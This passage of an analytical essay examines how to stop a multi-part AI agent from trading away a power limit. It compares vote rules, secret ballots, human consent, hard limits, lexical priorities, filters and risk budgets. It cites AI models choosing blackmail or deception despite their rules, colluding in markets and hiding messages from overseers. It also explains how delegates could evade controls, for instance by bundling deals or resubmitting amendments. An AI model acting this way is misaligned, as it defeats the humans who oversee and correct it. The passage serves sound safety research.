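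Calabresi and Melamed defend some bans on sales because a sale can harm third parties who would struggle to organize a payment to stop it. If Taney sells his land to Chase, a polluter, his neighbor Marshall's land loses value. Marshall could in principle pay Taney not to sell, but if many neighbors were affected, each would be tempted to leave the payment to the others. The people who might suffer from Expand are worse off than Marshall because they have no way to make Restraint an offer. *Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007) looks for general rules for when a government may override voluntary contracts, using only the Pareto principle. This is difficult because the usual case for free contract rests on the same principle.

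A ban might also be good for Restraint itself. Calabresi and Melamed compare some bans to Ulysses tying himself to the mast so that he couldn't give in to a temptation he foresaw. Restraint may sell its whole veto for too little because it underestimates how often dangerous proposals will come up. If it knew about this tendency, it would want the ban. If it didn't know, the designer would be acting paternalistically, but this doesn't seem to wrong anybody, since Restraint is only a utility function.

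The objection still holds when a trade harms nobody outside the agent. The staff may be happy with a short rental in return for shutting down the older computer system. Forbidding that deal would slow the charity's research without protecting anyone.

How often this happens depends on what the ban covers. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) examines rights that a whole community agrees to put in its constitution. Such rights can lead to a paradox like Sen's, but this should happen rarely and do little harm if the protected actions are well chosen. A designer might therefore let Restraint veto anything that affects its measure, and let it trade that veto except when a proposal involves lasting control of equipment.

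### Secret ballots

Under a secret ballot, people who sell their votes can't prove they voted as agreed. A program could likewise keep delegates from proving how they voted by telling them only which option won. Such a rule can work without making trading impossible. Calabresi and Melamed observe that when a right is very hard to trade, giving it to someone protects them nearly as well as making it inalienable.

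But a secret ballot hides very little about a veto. If Restraint is known to dislike Expand and Expand passes, everyone can tell that Restraint didn't block it. Health and Climate can therefore make what they offer Restraint depend on whether Expand passes instead of on Restraint's ballot.

Secrecy works better for ordinary votes, though a buyer can still learn something from the results. Casella and Macé explain that if two voters trade only when both would gain at once, each must give up a vote that decides an issue. Any worthwhile trade therefore changes the results. Suppose Health and Climate have 40 votes each on the budget, and Restraint has promised its 20 to Health. Health always wins if Restraint keeps its promise, and a coin toss decides if Restraint abstains. After one win, Health can't tell whether Restraint kept its promise, but if Restraint abstained every time, Health would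 win five votes in a row only about 3% of the time. The results would reveal less in a parliament with many small delegations whose preferences were uncertain.

Secret ballots fail if the delegates can inspect one another, which may be possible if they are parts of one program running on the same computers. Health could then run a copy of Restraint to see how it votes, without seeing the ballot. The delegates may also find ways to communicate that the designer didn't provide. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, warn that AI agents can hide messages to one another in ordinary outputs such as prices, the timing of actions or product descriptions.

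Keeping votes secret from everyone would make collusion harder to notice, so the program should still show the staff the full record. Secrecy also makes harmless deals harder, because no delegate can tell who kept a promise.

### Consent from outside the parliament

To stop the delegates from repealing these rules by unanimous vote, the designer can require the charity's staff to approve every change to the veto, the ban on promises, the cap or the measure of power. The staff could also approve exceptions so that the ban blocks fewer useful trades. For example, they could allow a trade that shuts down the older computer system in return for a short rental, if it suits everyone.

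The people who give this consent shouldn't gain from the changes they approve. A manager whose bonus depends on the charity's research output has much the same interest in Expand as Health and Climate do. The staff must also understand what they are approving, which is hard if Health supplies the forecasts.

Even careful reviewers make mistakes, and the delegates can resubmit a rejected amendment. If the staff wrongly approve a harmful amendment one time in twenty, the delegates have about a 64% chance of getting it through in 20 attempts. If two reviewers must both approve, and their mistakes are independent, the chance falls to about 5%. But two people who read the same misleading forecast will probably make the same mistake. Limiting how often the delegates can resubmit a proposal would help more, though it would also delay good changes.

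The delegates might also try to weaken the staff's control without amending anything. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that, other things being equal, a weaker human veto helps a capable agent pursue almost any settled goal. Clark makes exceptions for goals that depend on the welfare of the people who hold the veto and for agents that think those people's interventions would correct their mistakes.

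### Enforced rules and written instructions

If the delegates are language models, instructing Restraint never to sell its veto may not be enough to prevent a sale. Pierucci and colleagues argue that capable models may treat such instructions as non-binding when they get in the way of a goal. They cite simulations in which models such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 chose blackmail or deception while acknowledging that they were breaking the rules. They also cite studies of simulated markets in which models divided up the business without anyone telling them to.

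Their alternative is a *governance graph*, a formal description of who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how the system records and reviews evidence. Monitors enforce it while the agents are running by rewarding those that follow the rules and sanctioning those that break them. A companion paper uses the framework to stop firms' AI agents from learning to collude against consumers in a simulated market where firms choose how much to produce.

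Collusion between firms resembles an agreement between Health and Climate to gain power, so the market is a relevant test. But the market has no equivalent of Restraint, whose consent the other delegates need to buy. The simulations that Pierucci and colleagues cite give a designer good reason to distrust written instructions, but they don't show which kind of enforcement would protect a veto.

A ban enforced by sanctions could also fail, because the other delegates could offer Restraint enough to outweigh the penalty. Suppose Restraint loses 3 units whenever it sells its consent. Expand plus Decommission would then be worth −2 to it, so it would refuse. But if the agent scrapped all 10 units of its old holdings instead of 7, with the same loss per unit, the deal would again be worth +1 to Restraint, and Health and Climate would still gain about 5 each.

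Because a program counts the votes, it can treat any explicit promise to sell a veto as void, which can work better than a fine. This rule doesn't help when delegates exchange favors without a promise. Monitoring and sanctions may then be the best available tools, though a monitor would need some way to tell a returned favor from an honest vote.

| Rule | Vote trading | Side payments | Renegotiation | Gaps in the measure |
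|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto over everything in the measure | Stops trades over things Restraint could not otherwise block | Doesn't stop offers such as Decommission | No protection | No protection |
| Cumulative cap | Limits the total increase | Limits the total increase | Delegates can vote to raise it | Misses power that the measure misses |
| Non-transferable veto | Stops promises but not unspoken exchanges | Stops payment for a promise but not packages | Stops sale of the whole veto until delegates repeal the ban | No protection |
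| Separate vote on each increase in power | Little effect on trades between proposals | Stops packages if someone can identify the parts | No protection | No protection |
| Secret ballots | Make promised votes harder to check | Little effect when payment depends on the result | No protection | No protection |
| Outside consent to rule changes | No direct effect | No direct effect | Stops repeal unless the outsiders are misled or stand to gain | Stops delegates from changing the measure but doesn't repair it |

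## Placing the power limit outside the bargaining

A designer can also keep the power limit but leave Restraint out of the negotiations. Health and Climate still pursue their goals, and the limit becomes part of the rule that chooses between their proposals. No delegate can bargain away the limit, because enforcing it no longer depends on a delegate withholding consent.

### Penalties and hard limits

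Let V be the sum of Health's and Climate's utilities, assuming the designer has found a common scale for them, and let P be the amount that Restraint would lose. Wait has V = 0 and P = 0, Modest has V = 6 and P = 1, and Expand has V = 16 and P = 6. The agent could maximise V minus a penalty:

V − λP

Or it could maximise V subject to a hard limit:

P ≤ k

With λ = 5, Wait scores 0, Modest 1 and Expand −14, so the agent chooses Modest. With k = 1 it also chooses Modest, because the limit rules out Expand, and Modest is better than Wait.

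If the data centre looks much more useful, and V for Expand rises from 16 to 80, the penalty version scores Expand at 50 and chooses it. The agent with the limit still chooses Modest. No value of λ would make the penalty version choose Modest, because Modest beats Wait only if λ is below 6, and it now beats Expand only if λ is above 14.8.

The limit costs Health and Climate 74 units between them, which is a terrible waste if the estimate of 80 is right. But Health may have exaggerated. An agent that maximises V − 5P is easy to mislead in this way, because it chooses Expand as soon as the estimate of V passes 31. An agent with a hard limit ignores that estimate and relies on the measurement of P instead:

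| Change to the example | Choice with λ = 5 | Choice with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Modest | Modest |
| V for Expand rises to 80 | Expand | Modest |
| The measure gives Expand a P of 2.5 | Expand | Modest |
| The measure gives Modest a P of 1.1 | Modest | Wait |
| A contractor runs the data centre, and the measure gives it a P of 0 | Expand | Expand |

The hard limit tolerates a large error about Expand because Expand is far above the limit. But Modest is right at the limit, so a small error about it stops the agent from renting any computers. Neither version helps when the measure doesn't detect the power at all.

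Removing Restraint from the bargaining doesn't prevent the agent from exchanging old power for new, either. If P is a net figure, Expand plus Decommission has V = 12 and P = −1. This package is within the limit and better than Modest, so the agent takes over the data centre without any negotiation. The penalty version would choose Modest plus Decommission, which scores 32, over Expand plus Decommission, which scores 17. To block the package, the designer has to count increases in power without subtracting reductions.

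The limit must also apply to every possible outcome, not just the average. If only the average of P has to stay at or below 1, an agent that can choose at random could pick Expand with probability 1/6 and otherwise wait. When Expand is worth 80, this gamble has an average V of about 13, more than twice the V of Modest.

### One agent that has to beat the default

A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's shutdown proposal asked why the design needed delegates at all, and suggested a single agent that takes an action only if every utility function ranks it above the default. The agent would calculate the scores from its own model of the world, and would need another rule for choosing among the actions that pass.

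This test sets the same standard as a unanimous vote but involves no negotiation. No delegate can threaten to block everything, return a favor or trade away its veto, because the program only compares numbers. The default matters as much as before. If the default is to wait, Restraint's utility function rules out Modest and Expand but allows Expand plus Decommission. If the default is the larger supply contract, which lowers Restraint's utility by 7, Expand passes without Decommission.

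The result also depends on whether the agent tests single actions or whole plans. In the data contract case, going from patchwork to broad access lowers Restraint's score from 2 to 1. If the default is to keep current access, the agent can't make this move as a single action. But the whole contract, which includes the same move, passes as a plan because it gives both delegates an average of 2.30 instead of 2.19. A designer who wants the test to work like a veto has to apply it to each action, and the agent will then miss some gains that every utility function favors.

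### Lexical priority with a weighted sum

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives low impact a fixed place in an order of priorities. A *corrigible* agent is one that lets people correct it and shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five separate scores, from the most important to the least:

1. *Deference*: it waits for a person's approval before it acts.
2. *Switch access*: it doesn't change the chance that the off switch works.
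3. *Truthfulness*: everything it tells people is true.
4. *Low impact*: it changes as little as possible of what could be achieved on a set of auxiliary goals.
5. *Task*: it does its ordinary work well.

Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the agent actually maximises a weighted sum:

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

Large gaps between the weights produce the order, but only if the task score is bounded. Suppose the task score always lies between −1 and 1, and the smallest impact the designer wants to rule out has a penalty of 0.5. Improving the task score can then raise the total by at most 2α₅, while the impact subtracts at least 0.5α₄. If α₄ is more than four times α₅, no success at the task can make up for that impact.

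This avoids the problem that no numerical utility can represent an absolute prohibition, but the order is no longer absolute. If α₄ is six times α₅, the largest possible gain on the task outweighs any impact below 1/3, so a long series of small rentals could pass. The bound also limits how well the agent can choose between projects. If the designer caps V at 20, the agent values a project worth 80 the same as one worth 20, even when both are within the limit.

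The low-impact score adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that can't observe everything. The penalty is the average size of the change in the value it expects on each auxiliary goal:

U₄ = −(1/n) Σ |E[uᵢ now] − E[uᵢ after the action]|

The formula compares expected values, so it can fail to penalize a gamble. Suppose an action is equally likely to raise an auxiliary value from 0.5 to 1 or lower it to 0. The expected value stays at 0.5, so the penalty is zero, even though the action is certain to change the auxiliary value by a large amount.

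### What the guarantees cover

Nayebi's first theorem covers a one-round game in which the agent can act at once, ask for approval or shut down. If the gaps between the weights are large enough, the agent's best policy is to ask for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth and have a measured impact of zero. Within those limits, the agent does the task as well as it can.

A second theorem allows for errors in the scores and in planning, combined as ε. The chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or has a measurable impact is then at most C × ε, where C gets smaller as the gaps between the weights grow. With weights of 16, 12, 8, 6 and 1, and the same task bound and smallest impact as before, C is 1.25, so if ε is 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 1.25%. Most of that comes from low impact, which has the narrowest margin over the task.

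The result for many rounds is much weaker than it first appears. Let γ be how much the agent values each round relative to the one before, and let M be the sum of the first four weights plus the largest contribution the task can make. The theorem assumes that every safety margin is larger than:

2Mγ / (1 − γ)

The margin for low impact is always smaller than α₄. M is larger than 4α₄, because it includes α₄ and three larger weights. Both conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9, so the theorem covers only agents that care very little about the future. Larger gaps don't help, because they make M larger too. An agent that cares more about the future might break a rule once if doing so raised its scores in many later rounds. It might also behave well, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

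The upper bound on the chance of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, the formula multiplies the error by more than a billion, so the scores and the planning would have to be almost perfect for the bound to be useful.

Other parts of the design are more useful for limiting power. Any new agent the first one creates must have the same five scores. This rule would cover the contractor if it were a program the agent had built, but not if it were a person the agent had persuaded to buy the data centre. A person can also approve an action with a large impact, because deference ranks first. Nayebi's proof that the agent is at least as beneficial on average as doing nothing requires that its overseer switch it off whenever its action is expected to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself do no harm on average.

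If an attacker can rewrite the agent, no program can determine in every case whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, but Nayebi shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible. The available methods for scoring truthfulness and impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Agents that use tools for hours would need better methods.

### Lexical and weighted rules in experiments

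*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) tested lexical rules on agents that learned by trial and error. Each agent had one score for its task and another for its impact, and the researchers compared it with an ordinary agent that had only the task score. Under one rule, called *thresholded*, the agent first tried to reach a minimum impact score and then did as well as it could on the task.

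In one small grid world, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The agent can quickly push the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck for good, or take a few more steps and push it to the side. In another, the agent delivers two bottles. If it carries both at once, it has a 10% chance at each square of dropping one, and a dropped bottle breaks.

The thresholded agents could learn to balance the two scores, but some got stuck while learning. An agent that was still trying random moves could reach a position where every way of finishing the task seemed too likely to break the threshold, and it then stopped doing anything useful. It recovered only when it made fewer random moves and no longer reached such positions.

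Other researchers later compared the thresholded rule with a plain sum of the two scores on the same tasks, and rescaled the impact score to see how much the numbers mattered. These are average results during learning, including a penalty for lasting damage that the agents couldn't see:

| Task | Impact score | Plain sum | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Divided by 10 | −15.0 | −15.0 |
| Box | Original | −15.0 | 10.8 |
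| Box | Multiplied by 100 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| Breakable bottles | Original | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Breakable bottles | Multiplied by 10 | 5.6 | −0.2 |

On the box task, the threshold worked with the impact score at its original scale, while the plain sum worked only once the score counted a hundred times as much. But when the researchers divided the impact score by ten without changing the threshold, the thresholded agent did as badly as the plain sum, presumably because pushing the box into the corner no longer crossed the threshold. On the bottle task, the larger impact score helped the plain sum and hurt the thresholded agent. A designer who uses a lexical rule therefore still has to choose a number, a threshold instead of a weight, and either can be wrong.

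Work on lexical methods has continued outside low-impact tasks. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed learning methods for any number of ranked goals and proved that they converge to policies that respect the ranking. *LexiSafe* (2026) applies a ranking to agents that learn from recorded data. In one test, the agent had to avoid both crashes and speeding. Training first reduced whichever of the two was ranked higher, then the other, and only then improved performance on the task.

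### Errors from averaging and noise

Even with the right goals and thresholds, an agent can choose badly because of how it learns. In *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learn each action's average result on several scores and then apply a formula to those averages. The formulas in their examples produce a single number rather than a lexical order, but an agent that applies a limit to average results has the same problem.

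In one example, an outcome is worth twice the first score minus the product of the other two:

| Action | Scores | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| A, half the time | 7, −1, −5 | 9 |
| A, the other half | 7, −5, −1 | 9 |
| B, always | 8, −3, −3 | 7 |

A is always worth 9 and B is always worth 7, so the agent should choose A. But the formula gives only 5 for A's average scores of 7, −3 and −3, so an agent that stores averages prefers B. Vamplew and colleagues trained agents on this choice 100 times for each combination of settings. With learning rates of 0.7 or less, the agent settled on B in every run but one. Higher rates sometimes worked because the agent relied more on its latest result, but they are unlikely to suit more complicated tasks.

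The fix for a power limit is to store how likely each level of P is, not just its average. This takes more data, especially for rare outcomes, and a takeover would presumably be one.

The 2021 experiments also found that noisy estimates interfere with rules of this kind. A slight error in the estimated impact changes a weighted sum only slightly, but under a strict lexical order it can determine which action the agent takes. If one action has an estimated impact of 0.200 and another 0.201, the agent takes the first even if the second would do ten times as much for Health. The task matters only when two impact scores are exactly equal, which almost never happens with a continuous measure. The designer can round the scores or use a threshold, but small errors still matter for any action close to the cut-off. The problem is harder because researchers still have trouble even defining low impact,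 as Naiff and Goel conclude.

### Filters in present-day systems

A *filter* removes forbidden options before the agent compares the rest. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, build a filter around an existing agent without changing the agent. They object to designs that compress practical goals and moral limits into a single policy, because people then can't see or challenge the agent's reasons for acting.

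GRACE has three modules that act one after another. The Moral Module uses explicit logical rules to work out which types of action are permissible in the situation. The Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, chooses the most effective action of a permitted type. The Guard checks that action and blocks it if it breaks the rules. In the charity example, the Moral Module could forbid taking lasting control of equipment, and Health and Climate would bargain over the remaining actions. They would have nothing to offer the Moral Module, because it has no goals they could help with.

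They could still argue about how to describe a step. The Moral Module reasons about types of action, such as respecting a patient's privacy, while the agent carries out small steps, such as sending a command to another program. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a step with uncertain results belongs to a given type. For example, a ten-year lease on a data centre might or might not count as lasting control.

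A Moral Advisor outside the agent helps with such cases. The Advisor could be a user, a committee of experts or a set of rules the public has agreed on. When the agent does something wrong, the Advisor tells it what it should have done and why, and the Moral Module adds the reason to its rules. In a more advanced version, the Advisor might also settle disputes between the modules about what a rule means. The choice of Advisor matters because one who wants the agent to expand could gradually teach it that leases are fine.

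Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design with a therapy chatbot that has to weigh a patient's privacy against the risk of self-harm. They also report small working versions for a language model and an agent trained by trial and error, but leave a fuller evaluation for later.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes a short list of hard constraints. One of them forbids Claude from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power. Claude isn't supposed to weigh these constraints against the benefits of breaking them, however persuasive the argument. They restrict Claude's own actions rather than giving it a goal to promote, so they give Claude no reason to take power to keep it from someone worse. Claude can satisfy all of them at once by refusing, so they can't conflict.

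The constitution reserves the hard constraints for flagrant cases and leaves uncertain ones to Claude's general judgement, which does weigh harms against benefits. This keeps a remote possibility of harm from blocking ordinary work. It also means the constraints don't cover a slow accumulation of power in which no single step is flagrant. GRACE has a separate Guard, but the constitution works mainly through training, so the model that might take a forbidden action is also the one that has to recognise and refuse it.

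### Absolute priority for an unlikely view

Newberry and Ord's parliament gives each moral view votes in proportion to its credence so that an unlikely view can't take over. A filter removes that protection. If a designer gives only 2% credence to the view that power is bad in itself, that view gets two delegates in a parliament of 100. As a filter, it overrules the other 98 whenever a proposal exceeds the power limit, whatever is at stake. There would be equally good reason to give many other unlikely views their own filters, and together those filters could block almost everything.

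The designer could reply that the filter guards against the other delegates having the wrong goals or making bad forecasts, and doesn't represent a moral view. Its strictness should then depend on how likely such mistakes are and how much damage they could do, not on anyone's credence that power is bad. This seems to be the better defence, but it supports a narrower filter. Because a mistake about a short rental is easy to correct, the defence supports a limit on lasting control of equipment more than a ban on every increase in power.

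### Small risks

A limit that tolerated no risk of a breach would block almost every action, even an ordinary email that might persuade someone to give the agent more money. It would probably rule out waiting too, since the agent's existing holdings could come to give it more power even if it did nothing. The designer would therefore have to exempt waiting, the default, from the limit.

The usual alternative is to tolerate a small risk for each action. If the tolerated risk is 0.1% and the agent takes 1,000 actions with independent risks, the chance that at least one of them breaks the limit is:

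1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An automated agent might take that many actions in a day. To keep the total risk at 1%, the designer would have to lower the tolerance to about one in 100,000 per action. Such small probabilities are hard to estimate, and an agent that rounds them down to zero will allow everything.

The total risk also depends on how the risks are related. If all 1,000 actions are dangerous only when the same hidden flaw exists, and there is a 0.1% chance that it does, the total risk is just 0.1%. The designer may not know whether the risks are related in this way. A tolerance for each action also gives Health a reason to divide its projects. It could split one with a 0.5% risk into five parts with a risk of about 0.1% each, and all five would pass.

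A budget for the total risk prevents this. Each action uses up part of the budget, however Health divides the work, and the agent stops when nothing is left. With a budget of 1% and a risk of 0.1% per action, it stops after about ten actions. It then has to wait until people renew the budget. If they renew it automatically every morning, the total risk keeps growing as before.
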